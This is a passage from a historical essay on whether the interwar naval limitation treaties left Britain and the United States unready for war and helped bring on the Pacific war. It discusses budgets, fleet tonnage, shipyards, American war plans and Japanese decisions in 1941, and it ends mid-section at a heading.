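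British naval spending fell by 10 percent between 1929 and 1932, while army spending, which no treaty limited, fell by 12 percent. Some of the naval cut must have come from the treaty, since payments to private shipyards dropped from about £7.3 million in 1929 to £4.7 million in 1931. But the Depression would have forced some cuts anyway, and the yearly totals do not separate the two causes.

### Takahashi and the Japanese budget

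In Japan the treaty also gave officials an argument for cutting military spending. Finance minister Takahashi Korekiyo became prime minister in November 1921 after an assassin killed his predecessor. According to Maurer's article in The National Interest, he wanted to move money from the armed services to education and public works. He told the Diet, Japan's parliament, that because of the conference "we can reduce military expenditures and have a little surplus for the future."

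Japan had a large naval programme to cut. In December 1919 the Taranaki Daily News (1919), a New Zealand paper, carried a report from Tokyo that the next year's naval estimates equalled 30 percent of national revenue. The navy planned to build 207 vessels in eight years, including 8 capital ships, 82 destroyers and 70 submarines. The *Directory and Chronicle 1921* (1921) gives the special naval spending in the 1920-21 budget as 863 million yen, spread over the years to 1927, or about 108 million yen a year on average. The treaty cannot have saved all of it, because destroyers and submarines were not limited until 1930, but the eight capital ships were by far the largest vessels planned.

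Even after the cuts, Japan spent heavily on its forces. *War Finance Japan*, in 1914-1918-online, notes that military spending never fell below a quarter of government spending in any year between 1894 and 1945. If the navy accounted for 15 percent in 1924, the army and other military costs must have accounted for at least another 10 percent.

In the 1920s the treaty helped a politician who already wanted to economise, but the limits did little to hold down spending once the government in Tokyo wanted to spend more. The Japanese naval budget more than doubled between 1931 and 1934, from 211 million to 488 million yen, while both the 1922 and 1930 treaties were in force. A navy can spend money on aircraft, bases, crews and modernising old ships without exceeding its tonnage limit.

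Takahashi was back at the finance ministry in the 1930s and still resisting higher naval spending. He told a newspaper that he would oppose it even if Japan left the treaties. At the end of November 1935, after an all-night meeting, he accepted a compromise with the service ministers. The Otago Daily Times' *Japanese Budget* (1935) reported that, out of a total of £159 million, the navy got £40 million and the army £36 million, the most Japan had ever spent on its forces in peacetime. Rebel soldiers murdered him on 26 February 1936, ten months before the tonnage limits expired.

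## Fleets and shipyards: did limitation leave Britain and America unready?

With few exceptions, the treaties stopped Britain and America from building new battleships until 1937, but both countries had fewer modern warships of most other types than the treaties allowed. Congress did more than the treaties to keep the American navy small. The treaties probably did more harm in Britain, where the loss of battleship orders hurt the firms that made armour and heavy guns.

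### The case against the treaties

The charge that limitation left the navies unready dates from 1922, when Dudley Knox and other American officers attacked the treaty at once. An April 1922 naval article, reproduced by Teaching American History, predicted that in a war Japan could take Guam and most of the Philippines within about two weeks, and that the United States would need about three years to win back a base in the region. This was close to what happened. Guam fell in December 1941, and American troops did not return until July 1944.

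Samuel Eliot Morison blamed the treaties for the lives and money that the United States spent on recovering Pacific islands. Correlli Barnett made a similar complaint about their effect on Britain. Harlow Hyde's *Scraps of Paper* (1988) attacked the interwar disarmament treaties as a group, and Elmo Zumwalt, a former head of the U.S. Navy, endorsed its argument. Ernest May called Hyde's book polemical in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's edited volume, but Goldstein and Maurer make much the same charge in their introduction, writing that because of the limits Britain and the United States "did not rearm quickly enough in the 1930s."

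The argument is most convincing where it concerns time. A battleship or large aircraft carrier took three years or more to build. If a country orders no battleships for a decade, even under a treaty that every side obeys, its armour mills and gun factories close or shrink, and their skilled workers find other jobs. When danger comes, the government can vote money at once but has to wait years for the ships. Democracies may be especially exposed to this if they are as slow to give up on a treaty as the Sprouts thought.

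The treaties are to blame only if they kept the fleets small, and a navy that never built up to its treaty limits was small for some other reason.

### What the navies were allowed and what they built

In March 1934, during a Senate debate on new ships, David Walsh compared the three largest navies with the limits set by the 1922 and 1930 treaties. He expected that when the treaties ran out at the end of 1936, the United States would be 102 modern ships short of its limit, Britain would be 64 short, and Japan would have everything it was allowed.

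Figures printed in the Congressional Record for 1 March 1937, two months after the limits lapsed, largely support him. The table below shows each navy's modern tonnage in service as a share of its treaty allowance. A ship counts as modern if it was not yet old enough to be replaced under the treaty rules. All three navies also kept some older ships.

| Share of allowance filled, March 1937 | United States | Britain | Japan |
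|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | 60% | 85% | 84% |
| Heavy cruisers | 84% | 98% | 99% |
| Light cruisers | 49% | 68% | 87% |
| Destroyers | 29% | 74% | 96% |
| Submarines | 64% | 86% | 115% |

Japan was close to its treaty ceiling in most types of ship, so the treaties may well have restrained it. The United States was far below its ceiling in everything except heavy cruisers. The 1930 treaty allowed it nearly 50 percent more destroyer tonnage than Japan, but in 1937 Japan had more than twice America's tonnage of modern destroyers. American admirals disliked the treaty ratios, but they would have been much better off if Congress had paid for the fleet the ratios allowed.

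The gap predated 1937. According to a Senate committee's figures for February 1932, Japan's heavy cruisers, built and under construction, totaled exactly the 108,400 tons it was allowed. The United States had less than half its allowed tonnage of light cruisers and was building no more. StrategyPage, reviewing John Jordan's history of the five fleets in the 1920s, notes that the United States let its navy fall below the permitted level to save money and lost ground to Japan.

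Britain had nearly all the heavy cruisers the treaty allowed but was well short of its limits in light cruisers and destroyers, where the Treasury restricted building more than the treaty did.

Battleships were different because the building holiday bound everyone. Without it, Britain and America could have started replacing their oldest battleships in 1931. A fair argument that limitation left them unready therefore has to rest mainly on battleships and the industries that supplied them.

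### Congress and the American fleet

The U.S. Navy asked for more ships throughout the early 1930s and got few. In October 1930 its General Board, the committee of senior officers that advised on shipbuilding, proposed a programme to reach the treaty limits by 1936, but Congress did not adopt it. In September 1931, six days before Japan attacked Manchuria, the chairman of the House committee that controlled spending told reporters there was no need to build up to the limits, because "no wars are on now and no wars are in sight."

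The attack did not persuade Congress to fund more ships. In January 1932 Carl Vinson, the new chairman of the House naval committee, proposed building 120 ships for $616 million, but the proposal never reached a vote. A similar bill passed the Senate, but the House ignored it. President Herbert Hoover, facing the Depression, wanted no new ships started in the 1932-33 budget year.

In February 1933 the US Senate voted to cut every department's spending by 5 percent. The navy secretary warned that he would have to lay up three battleships, two aircraft carriers and 25 smaller warships, which would leave the navy two-thirds as strong as Japan's. No treaty had required anything like this, and Congress dropped the cut.

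The treaties did affect these decisions indirectly, because politicians kept expecting another one. In the mid-1920s Congress authorised eight large cruisers but paid for only two. Roger Dingman, in his U.S. Naval Institute article, suggests that this reflected hopes that the next conference would limit such ships. Hoover held back partly because he hoped for further cuts from the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932. In 1934 a congressman from Kansas argued against building ships that a new treaty might force the country to scrap, as the 1922 treaty had. These cases are probably the best American evidence for the critics, because the prospect of a new limit discouraged building even where the existing limits left plenty of room.

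### The 1934 Vinson-Trammell Act

Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933 and reversed Hoover's policy. In June he gave the navy $238 million from a public works fund meant to create jobs. The navy used it to start two aircraft carriers, four cruisers, twenty destroyers and four submarines. The navy's supporters pointed out that 85 to 90 percent of a warship's cost went on wages.

Vinson then brought back his plan, and Roosevelt signed the Vinson-Trammell Act on 27 March 1934. It authorised the navy to build up to the treaty limits, with one more carrier, 99,200 tons of destroyers and about 35,500 tons of submarines, and to replace other ships as they grew old. This came to 102 warships at an estimated cost of $380 million. Congress still had to vote the money each year, but the act replaced yearly arguments over individual ships with a programme that planners expected to finish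 by about 1942. Every second ship of each type had to be built in a government yard, and private builders could make no more than 10 percent profit. The president could suspend the programme if the powers agreed on new limits.

The treaties helped Vinson because their ceilings gave Congress a definite fleet size to aim for. Senator Henrik Shipstead of Minnesota, who opposed both the 1930 treaty and the act, teased his colleagues that anyone who had voted for the treaty ought to vote for the ships. The Senate passed the bill 65 to 18.

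In the master's thesis *An Analysis of the Causal Factors Behind the United States Navy's Warship-Building*, Barrett (2005), an American naval officer, treats economic recovery as the main reason for building warships until 1937 and foreign danger as the main reason after that. If that is right, the Depression first delayed American rearmament and then helped to start it, and the treaties had a minor effect on the timing.

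Even so, the ships took years to arrive. In January 1939 the United States still had fewer carriers, submarines and modern destroyers in service than Japan. By Barrett's count, Congress funded 586 warships between 1933 and 1941. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the navy had 343 warships in service and another 344 under construction. American yards could evidently build on a huge scale by then, though in May 1937 naval planners had worried about finding enough yards to build submarines. In 1941 the navy still needed the two or three years that an earlier start would have given it.

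The treaties caused part of that delay for one type of ship, the battleship. Congress funded the first two new battleships in June 1936, and they joined the fleet in 1941. Without the holiday, work on new battleships could have begun in 1931, but Congress was very unlikely to fund them when it would not pay for destroyers. Roosevelt might have started some in 1933 or 1934. The holiday therefore delayed American battleship building by perhaps three years.

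### How the limits changed American ships and plans

Some historians go further and argue that the limits made the U.S. Navy better. In a review of John Kuehn's 2008 book, *Agents of Innovation*, Pearlman (2010) explains how they could have done so. The freeze on battleships pushed the navy to put its money and ideas into aircraft carriers and submarines, which had more room to improve. The treaty also barred new American bases in the western Pacific, so the navy designed ships that could travel much further without refuelling, built floating dry docks and expanded its transport. By the Second World War, it could fight Japan across the ocean without permanent bases in the western Pacific.

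There is good evidence that officers at the time reasoned this way. In 1925 Admiral Edward Eberle, the head of the navy, proposed making up for the missing bases with longer-range submarines, more carrier aircraft, and modernised battleships and large cruisers. The submarines later sank much of the merchant shipping that Japan depended on.

The argument about carriers is less straightforward, because the 1922 treaty capped them too. The navy converted two unfinished battlecruisers, which it would otherwise have had to scrap, into the large carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. These counted as 66,000 of the 135,000 tons the treaty allowed, leaving 69,000 for the rest. In 1927 the General Board settled on 13,800 tons as the best size for a carrier, partly because it wanted as many ships as possible and 69,000 tons would make exactly five. The navy built one, the *Ranger*, and then found that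 newer aircraft needed bigger ships. The next two were 20,000 tons each, which left only about 14,500 tons for another, so the navy had to build a small one. By March 1937 its carriers, finished and unfinished, added up to exactly 135,000 tons.

The limits encouraged officers to try new things, some of which were mistakes. The 1930 treaty, for example, allowed navies to put flight decks on some cruisers, and the General Board became keen on a 10,000-ton ship with nine 6-inch guns at the front and a deck for about 24 aircraft behind them. Studies at the Naval War College suggested that it would beat a heavy cruiser whenever the weather allowed it to launch its planes. By 1934, with more money available for proper carriers, the Board doubted the idea, and the navy never built such a ship.

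Comparing navies makes it harder to give the treaties most of the credit. In *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies*, Hone and Mandeles (1987) point out that Britain, Japan and the United States all had to absorb new technology while coping with arms treaties and smaller budgets. They did not all respond well. By Dingman's account, the Japanese navy focused on one decisive battle and wasted money on the world's largest battleships while neglecting the defence of its merchant ships against submarines. Kuehn attributes the difference to how the navies worked. The American General Board listened to officers of any rank and from any branch, whereas the British and Japanese navies were more hierarchical and divided into factions.

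The US Navy's habit of war gaming, which was older than the treaties, also helped it prepare. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Recapturing the Interwar Navy's Strategic Magic* rejects the popular idea that admirals devoted to battleships left the navy unready for war. It credits three decades of war games at the Naval War College with producing the plan for a three-year campaign against Japan. The treaties and tight budgets probably made the officers' work more urgent.

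The American defeats of 1941 and 1942 are mostly poor evidence against the treaties. A few more battleships would not have prevented the surprise at Pearl Harbor. Morison had a stronger argument about Guam and the Philippines, because the treaty did stop the United States from strengthening its bases there. But that restriction expired at the end of 1936, and Congress left Guam almost undefended for the next five years. The treaties delayed America's new battleships, and the hope of further treaties gave politicians an excuse to wait. Otherwise, the navy was weak in 1941 mainly because of what Congress and Hoover had refused to pay for.

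### British shipyards and armour

The case against the treaties is stronger for Britain than for America, because Britain relied more on private firms whose main customer for heavy armour and large guns was the Royal Navy. Christopher Miller's *Planning and Profits*, a history of these firms between 1918 and 1941, traces an "unquestionable decline" in their capacity to the years before 1931, when the Admiralty struggled to justify new ships against Treasury opposition. The Treasury could cite the Ten Year Rule, but the treaty had also removed the Admiralty's best reason for ordering battleships.

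Judging by the budget figures, the treaty may have deprived private shipyards of about as much work as the navy gave them. Eight battleships built over six years, at the price of the *Nelson* and the *Rodney*, would have cost Britain £10 million a year, though some of that would have gone to the navy's own dockyards. The Admiralty paid private yards less than that even in 1927, when they were busy with the new cruisers. If Parliament would have paid for only four battleships, the yards lost half as much.

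Cruiser orders could not fully replace battleship work. They kept slipways busy and shipwrights employed, but a cruiser had much thinner armour than a battleship and needed no 15- or 16-inch guns, so the makers of armour and heavy guns suffered most directly from the treaty. The yards also depended on orders for merchant ships, which collapsed in the Depression. Palmers, a firm at Jarrow in north-east England that had built both battleships and cruisers, closed its yard in 1934 under a scheme in which shipbuilders bought up and shut surplus yards. The naval treaties alone do not explain closures like this.

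Britain's shipbuilding industry had declined, but it could still take on a large rearmament programme after 1936. The Admiralty began two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could. By March, Britain had 333,000 tons of warships under construction or already funded. The United States had 344,000 tons and Japan only 90,000, although Japan had not yet begun its giant battleships.

British industry could no longer build warships as fast as it had before the First World War. The new battleship *King George V* took nearly four years to complete, while the *Queen Elizabeth*, begun in 1912 when the industry was at its height, had taken a little over two. The later ship's greater size and complexity explain part of the difference. British mills also could not make enough armour, so in 1938 Britain ordered some from Czechoslovakia. The lost capacity probably delayed each large ship by months,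 and it limited how many the country could build at once.

### Was the Royal Navy in decline?

Goldrick (2011), a lecture by an Australian naval officer, sums up the popular view that the interwar Royal Navy failed, misjudging its enemies and not foreseeing what aircraft and submarines would do. Some historians think this failure has been exaggerated. According to Dingman, who cites John Ferris, Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as America and Japan combined in the years after the Washington treaty. The two battleships that the treaty allowed only Britain to begin must have added to that total, but a navy building at that rate was not simply in decline.

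Maiolo (2014), in *Did the Royal Navy Decline between the Two World Wars?*, calls the decline a myth and points to the Admiralty's efforts to hold back other naval powers. On this view, the treaties partly served that purpose. If rivals accepted limits on the size and guns of their ships, Britain's existing fleet would stay useful for longer and its replacements would cost less.

British efforts to limit warships through diplomacy in the 1930s had mixed results. In 1933 Britain asked the United States to give up its plan for 10,000-ton light cruisers. The Americans refused, and Britain ended up building large ones itself. By January 1937 Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union had all indicated that they would accept the 14-inch limit on battleship guns in the 1936 treaty, but Japan would not. The United States then changed its new battleships to 16-inch guns, while Britain's *King George V*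 class kept the smaller ones. The Admiralty still saw enough value in the treaties to discuss in August 1939, days before war with Germany, whether any part of them could be saved. It decided that too little would survive to be worth the effort.

On Maiolo's argument, any harm the treaties did to British industry has to be weighed against the foreign ships they prevented or made smaller. That does not undo the harm, since Britain could restrain its rivals by treaty and still be short of armour plate in 1938.

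### Singapore and the defeats of 1941-42

Britain's worst naval defeat came in south-east Asia, where it had no large fleet in peacetime. It relied on a base at Singapore, which the 1922 treaty allowed it to build. If Japan threatened war, the main fleet would sail there from Europe. The plan could work only if Europe was peaceful enough for Britain to spare the ships.

In December 1941 Britain was already fighting Germany and Italy, and it sent one modern battleship, the *Prince of Wales*, and one old battlecruiser, the *Repulse*. Japanese aircraft sank both off Malaya on 10 December. Singapore surrendered in February 1942 to an army that had advanced overland.

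Dingman, drawing on Kuehn, argues that the 1922 treaty contributed to this defeat by prolonging British superiority and reinforcing the admirals' conservative habits, so that they trusted too much in battleships and in Singapore as a deterrent. This is plausible but hard to test. The same treaty is supposed to have made American admirals more inventive, so it cannot fully explain British conservatism.

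The treaties also limited Britain's choices more directly. After 1930 Britain had only fifteen capital ships for the whole world, one fewer than Jellicoe had wanted for the Pacific alone. But his fleet would have been too expensive in any case, since running it would have taken about a quarter of Britain's naval spending in the 1920s.

The *Prince of Wales* was one of two battleships begun on the day the treaty holiday on building battleships ended, and Japanese bombers and torpedo planes sank it within hours. More ships like it would have helped Britain against Germany and Italy, and might have let it send a stronger force east, but without air cover they would have been in the same danger. The treaties and the Treasury were both to blame for Britain entering the war with few modern battleships and a shortage of armour. The loss of Singapore had more to do with Britain's plan to use one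 fleet against enemies on opposite sides of the world.

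## Archives and war plans: did the treaties help bring on the Pacific war?

The naval treaties probably did little to bring on the Pacific war while they lasted, but their collapse may have affected when the war began. After the limits lapsed at the end of 1936, the United States eventually started building a fleet that Japan could not match. By late 1941 Japanese commanders thought they had to fight soon or lose any chance of winning. They were in that position mainly because of Japan's war in China, its alliance with Germany and the American oil embargo, none of which had much to do with naval limits.

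The surviving records include American war plans from the whole period and the private statements of Japanese leaders as they decided on war. They are better evidence of motives than budgets or fleet lists. But a war plan shows what officers prepared for, which may differ from what they expected or wanted. American officers, for example, also spent the 1920s planning for a war with Britain.

### Bases in the western Pacific

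The April 1922 article reproduced by Teaching American History argued that Article XIX's freeze on American bases left Japan in control of the western Pacific because of the distances involved. Hawaii is 2,100 miles from San Francisco, Guam is 3,300 miles beyond Hawaii, and Manila is 1,500 miles beyond Guam. The author estimated that without a base on the way, the American battle fleet would be powerless more than about 2,000 miles west of Hawaii, however large it was. If Guam had strong defences, the fleet could refuel there and cut the supply lines of any Japanese force in the Philippines. The author therefore dismissed the dispute over whether Japan should have 60 or 70 percent of American strength as "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real aim of keeping American bases out of the region.

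A rule of thumb from the period supports this argument. Zimm's *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2* reports that American officers assumed a fleet lost 10 percent of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles between it and its main base. A fleet fighting in the western Pacific, 3,000 miles from its base, would keep only 70 percent of its strength. The last column below applies the same rule to a fleet with a base 1,000 miles away, which the Americans might have had if they had developed Guam.

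| Japan's share of American strength | American to Japanese strength, 3,000 miles from base | American to Japanese strength, 1,000 miles from base |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7 to 6 | 9 to 6 |
| 70% | 7 to 7 | 9 to 7 |

By this rule, Japan was safer with 60 percent and no American base nearby than with 70 percent and an American base within 1,000 miles. The rule was crude, but it helps explain why Japan accepted the lower ratio in exchange for Article XIX. Maurer concludes in The National Interest that the exchange gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific.

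However, the United States had been weak there long before 1922. *The Beginnings of Pacific Strategy*, a chapter of the U.S. Army's official history of the war, says army and navy planners concluded in 1907 that the country would have to start on the defensive against Japan. The following year they chose Pearl Harbor over the Philippines as the main Pacific base. The U.S. Naval Institute's *America's Asiatic Fleet* (2011) adds that the peacetime navy was large enough to control only one ocean, and the Atlantic came first. Guam was still a minor naval station in 1922, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Guam Our Western Outpost* calls the treaty only "a further blow" to its development.

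Hughes accepted Article XIX because he believed Congress would never pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime. If he was right, the clause mostly banned bases that Congress would not have funded anyway. The ban could have mattered if Congress had changed its mind after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, but Congress was still refusing to pay for destroyers then, and it neglected Guam even after the ban expired.

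### War Plan Orange before and after 1922

War Plan Orange was the American plan for a war with Japan. Planners gave each possible enemy a colour, and Britain was red. The Joint Board, a committee of senior army and navy officers, revised the plan many times. The main versions appear in *The Beginnings of Pacific Strategy* and in William Braisted's essay in Goldstein and Maurer.

| Version | How the fleet would reach Japan | What planners expected in the Philippines |
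|---|---|---|
| 1919-20 | In stages, capturing the Japanese-held Marshall and Caroline Islands on the way | The islands would fall long before the fleet arrived |
| 1924 | By a quick dash to Manila or in stages, as the fleet commander chose | The garrison would hold Manila Bay until the fleet arrived |
| 1929 | By either route, but only once the president approved | The garrison would deny Manila Bay to Japan for as long as it could |
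| 1935 | In stages, through the Marshalls and Carolines | The garrison would try to hold Manila Bay for the fleet |
| 1938 | The plan stressed defence of the eastern Pacific and said little about an advance | Many army planners thought the islands could not hold out |

In 1920, before the treaty, the Joint Board wanted a main fortified base at Guam, which it thought would let American forces in the Philippines deter an attack. Article XIX ruled out the base, and Braisted writes that naval planners worked until the Second World War to overcome this handicap.

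At first, the treaty made American plans bolder. The planners expected to lose Guam at once, which left Manila Bay as the best site for a base. Leonard Wood, the governor-general of the Philippines, also protested that giving up the islands and retaking them later would dishonour the nation. The 1924 plan therefore allowed for an immediate dash across the Pacific, but the United States lacked the means for it. The fleet needed a floating dry dock for its largest ships, and building one would take 18 months. The plan also called for sending 50,000 soldiers, more than a third of the army. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, thought it "more than probable" that the Philippines would fall early in a war.

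Later estimates were worse. In 1928 the U.S. Army calculated that Japan could send 300,000 men to the Philippines within 30 days. The defenders had 11,000 troops, about 6,000 local police, nine bombers and eleven fighters. In 1933 the commander of Corregidor, the fortified island at the mouth of Manila Bay, called sending the fleet to the Philippines early in a war "literally an act of madness." He wanted the United States to withdraw to a line from Alaska through Hawaii to Panama.

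These plans are good evidence that Article XIX made the Philippines easier to capture and an American counter-attack slower, but weak evidence that it caused the war, since Japan had this local advantage for almost twenty years before attacking. Stronger bases might have deterred Japan, or might have alarmed it. When the United States began strengthening the Philippines in 1941, the Japanese army's chief of staff, Sugiyama Hajime, cited the growing American defences as a reason to attack soon.

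### The end of the Anglo-Japanese alliance

Some general histories treat the end of Britain's 1902 alliance with Japan as a blunder that helped to cause the Pacific war, because Britain lost its influence over an ally. Best (2006), in *The 'ghost' of the Anglo-Japanese Alliance*, calls this a myth at odds with much of the detailed scholarship. He argues that the British political right remembered the alliance as closer than it had been and used that memory to attack the new internationalism of the interwar years. Memoirs published after 1945 reinforced the myth, as did histories of British decline in the 1960s and 1970s, the period when Correlli Barnett attacked the Washington conference.

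The Anglo-Japanese alliance had a mixed record of restraining Japan. In 1915, while the alliance was in force, Japan presented China with the Twenty-One Demands, a list of concessions that would have given Japan great influence over China.

Keeping the Anglo-Japanese alliance would also have made naval limits much harder to agree. Before the Washington conference, the U.S. Navy's General Board advised that if the alliance continued, the United States would need a fleet equal to the British and Japanese fleets combined. The Board thought the alliance could be directed only against America. Neither Britain nor Japan was likely to accept a treaty on those terms, so keeping the alliance would probably have meant giving up the naval limits.

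American planners thought that Britain restrained Japan with or without an alliance. In 1928 they estimated that Japan would not risk war with the United States unless Britain was "seriously involved elsewhere" or had promised not to interfere. This was only an American guess about Japanese thinking, but it fits what happened in 1941, when Japan attacked while Britain was tied down fighting Germany. If the planners were right, the European war did more to free Japan to attack than the end of the alliance did.

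### Ten years of calm

On a more favourable view, the treaties gave Japan and the United States a decade to settle their differences. Some Japanese leaders wanted to do so. Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation at Washington, regarded avoiding war with America through diplomacy as "the essence of national defense." Takahashi, as prime minister, wanted to cooperate with Britain and America and show restraint towards China. Dingman notes in his U.S. Naval Institute article that in 1930 another prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, defended the London treaty partly by arguing that rejecting it would start an arms race Japan could not win.

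The Americans were also careful at times. In 1925 the fleet sent 56 ships from Hawaii to Australia and New Zealand to show that it could operate far from home. The distance was roughly that from Pearl Harbor to Manila, but the fleet never made a trial voyage to the Philippines. Braisted thinks the navy avoided one out of consideration for Japan.

Both countries' forces still kept preparing for war with each other. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy* reports that Japan's defence policy, revised just after the Washington treaty, named the United States and Russia as the most likely enemies. The American estimate of 1928 listed four possible causes of war: China, immigration, the security of the Philippines and Japan's wish to dominate the Far East at sea. The naval limits dealt directly with only the last of these. The Nine-Power Treaty covered China,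 but it had no means of enforcement.

The dispute over China ended the calm in September 1931, when Japanese army officers began the conquest of Manchuria. The naval limits were in full force at the time. Goldstein and Maurer write in their introduction that the conquest exposed the "flimsiness" of the Washington agreements. That is fair as a judgment of the political treaties but less fair of the limits on battleships, which could not have stopped an army already stationed in Manchuria. The limits probably helped keep relations at sea calm in the 1920s and strengthened the civilians who wanted peace, but they did not settle the main quarrel, which was over China.

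### The naval race and the closing window

Stephen Pelz's *Race to Pearl Harbor* (1974) argues that the race to war began with the failed London conference of 1935-36. That thesis is in some ways a defence of the naval limits, because it attributes the danger to their loss.

The Japanese navy had military reasons for wanting to leave the treaties, and many of its officers also resented being allowed a smaller fleet than America's. The navy planned to weaken the American fleet with submarines and light warships as the Americans crossed the Pacific, then defeat what was left in one large battle. Zimm reports that in repeated war games of this plan, the navy never found the American fleet quickly enough to make it work. Japanese designers were also struggling to fit what the navy wanted into the permitted sizes. The *Nachi* class of cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by at least 1,000 tons.

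The naval race began slowly after the treaty limits lapsed. The American fleet was still below those limits, so Japan's navy had about 70 percent as much total tonnage as the American fleet, the share that Japanese officers thought they needed to win a war. Maurer and Maurer write in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (2023) that President Roosevelt at first held back from a large build-up because he hoped to draw Japan into new talks. He changed this policy in the late 1930s as war spread in Asia and Europe.

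The largest increase came in 1940, when Germany conquered France and threatened Britain. Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which was meant to give the United States enough ships to fight in the Atlantic and the Pacific at once. Zimm describes the expansion approved that summer as a doubling of the fleet's total tonnage. By his count, the two countries had these surface warships under construction on 1 December 1941:

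| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 8 | 4 |
| Aircraft carriers | 5 | 3 |
| Heavy cruisers | 4 | 1 |
| Light cruisers | 22 | 4 |
| Destroyers | 43 | 9 |

The American ships total 82, far fewer than Barrett's count of 344, which probably includes submarines and ships not yet under construction.

Japanese naval planners foresaw the consequences. *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, a postwar study by former Japanese officers, gives the navy's forecasts. The table below compares them with the treaty ratio and Zimm's figure for 1936.

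| Date | Japan's navy as a share of America's |
|---|---|
| 1922-36, treaty limit for capital ships | 60% |
| 1936, total tonnage | about 70% |
| December 1941 | about 70%, or 75% counting only ships fit for action |
| 1943, forecast | about 50% at best |
| 1944, forecast | 30% or less |

Five years without limits had thus left Japan with about the same share as in 1936, and it expected that share to fall by more than half within three years. The planners thought that Japan could build at most 300,000 tons of warships a year, even if it put all its resources into shipbuilding, and that the United States could build five or six times as much without great difficulty. They expected an even wider gap in the air, with the Japanese navy receiving 12,000 aircraft in 1944 and the American forces more than 100,000. The former officers wrote after Japan's defeat, so hindsight may have influenced their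 account, but the 1941 statements they reproduce are consistent with it.

On 1 November 1941 the navy minister, Shimada Shigetaro, told other leaders that the navy had a very good chance of winning the early battles, though he had little confidence in victory if the war reached a third year. He preferred diplomacy if it could succeed, but warned that if talks dragged on and then failed, Japan would have to fight at a serious disadvantage. Three days later Nagano Osami, the chief of the Navy General Staff, also said the chances were good if the war started in early December. Nagano had led the Japanese delegation that walked out of the London conference in 1936. Time's *Battle of the Pacific*, a wartime profile of him, says that after he went home, industry rather than any treaty limited the size of Japan's fleet.

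Sugiyama made the argument most fully at a conference with the emperor on 5 November. He warned that every day of delay worsened Japan's position because it could not keep up with American arms production, especially of aircraft. He added that the Americans, British, Dutch and Chinese were starting to coordinate their defences, and that by spring Japan might have to fight the Soviet Union as well. Together these statements are strong evidence for what Maurer and Maurer call Japan's "window of opportunity."

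The prospect of falling further behind the United States explains why Japan's leaders wanted to fight in December 1941 rather than two years later, but not why they were willing to fight at all. Countries often fall behind stronger ones without attacking them, and Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned about two months before it against starting a war with so little chance of success.

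### China, Germany and oil

Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, makes little reference to naval limits and thinks the root cause of the war was Japanese aggression in east Asia. Japan had been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937 and wanted to extend its empire to the oil, rubber and tin of south-east Asia. Its choice of ally also made conflict with America more likely. A Japanese chronology, *Fourth Year of the China Incident (1940)*, records that Japanese troops entered northern French Indochina on 23 September 1940. Four days later Japan signed its alliance with Germany and Italy, and the United States stopped selling it scrap iron.

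The final crisis began in July 1941, when Japan occupied southern Indochina. From there its forces could threaten British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Roosevelt froze Japanese assets and stopped oil exports, which by Record's figures cut off 80 percent of the oil Japan needed. The United States wanted Japan to leave Indochina and China before normal trade resumed. Record argues that Japanese leaders saw only two alternatives to war, giving up their empire on the Asian mainland or watching their economy collapse, and could accept neither.

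The Japanese records support him that oil was important. On 6 September 1941 Nagano warned a conference with the emperor that stocks of oil and other war materials were falling "day by day" (*Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*). The conference resolved to complete preparations for war by the end of October, according to JACAR, a Japanese government archive. Its decision committed Japan to decide on war "forthwith" if diplomacy showed no prospect of success by early October (*Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941 (Tentative Translation)*). Japan had at most about two years of oil in reserve, so its fuel would run out at about the time its navy expected to fall to half of America's strength.

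Some American writers go much further and claim that Roosevelt provoked Japan on purpose to join the war against Germany. An article in Prologue, the U.S. National Archives' magazine, finds no support for this in archival research. Record instead blames the Americans for miscalculating, because many officials assumed that no sensible Japanese leader would attack a country with ten times Japan's industrial strength. They expected the embargo to restrain Japan, but it pushed Japan to seize the Dutch oilfields. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering.

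The oil embargo explains the urgency of 1941 better than the naval race does. American shipbuilding would become a threat only in 1943 and 1944, so Japan could have waited some months to see whether relations improved. But without oil, its fleet would eventually be unable to sail, whatever its size. The two pressures also strengthened each other, because Japan's navy might have been more willing to bargain if it had expected to grow relative to America's.

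### If Japan had stayed in the treaties

If Japan had accepted the 60 percent ratio again in 1936, its army would probably still have gone to war in China the next year, just as it had seized Manchuria while the treaties were in force. Japan would still have needed foreign oil, and its move into Indochina would still have threatened the British and Dutch colonies.

The limits would probably not have survived the war in Europe either. The 1922 treaty let a country at war suspend its obligations, and let the others follow if they could not agree on changes. Britain could have used this rule in September 1939, and the German victories of 1940 would have given the United States the same reasons to double its fleet. Japanese planners would then have faced much the same forecast for 1944. The gap in aircraft production would also have been the same, because no treaty limited the number of land-based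 aircraft a country could build.

The evidence therefore links Pearl Harbor more closely to the American building programme of 1940 than to the failed conference of 1936. Pelz's argument is stronger for the years between 1936 and 1940. If Japan had stayed in the treaty system, it could not have begun its giant battleships in 1937 without breaking the treaty, and the officers who favoured cooperation might have kept more influence in the navy. That could have mattered in 1941, when Japan could not go to war in the Pacific without the navy's agreement. But to avoid the war, those officers would also have had to persuade the army to leave China, because the United States had made withdrawal a condition for selling Japan oil again.

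## Rank and resentment: what the unequal ratios did in Japan

Japan's naval planners had a serious military reason for wanting 70 percent of American strength rather than 60. But that reason does not explain why Japan in 1934 demanded full equality with a country it could not hope to outbuild, or why it left the treaties when the other powers refused. Resentment of Japan's lower rank explains part of this, and so does a long struggle for control of the Japanese navy.

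### The case for 70 percent

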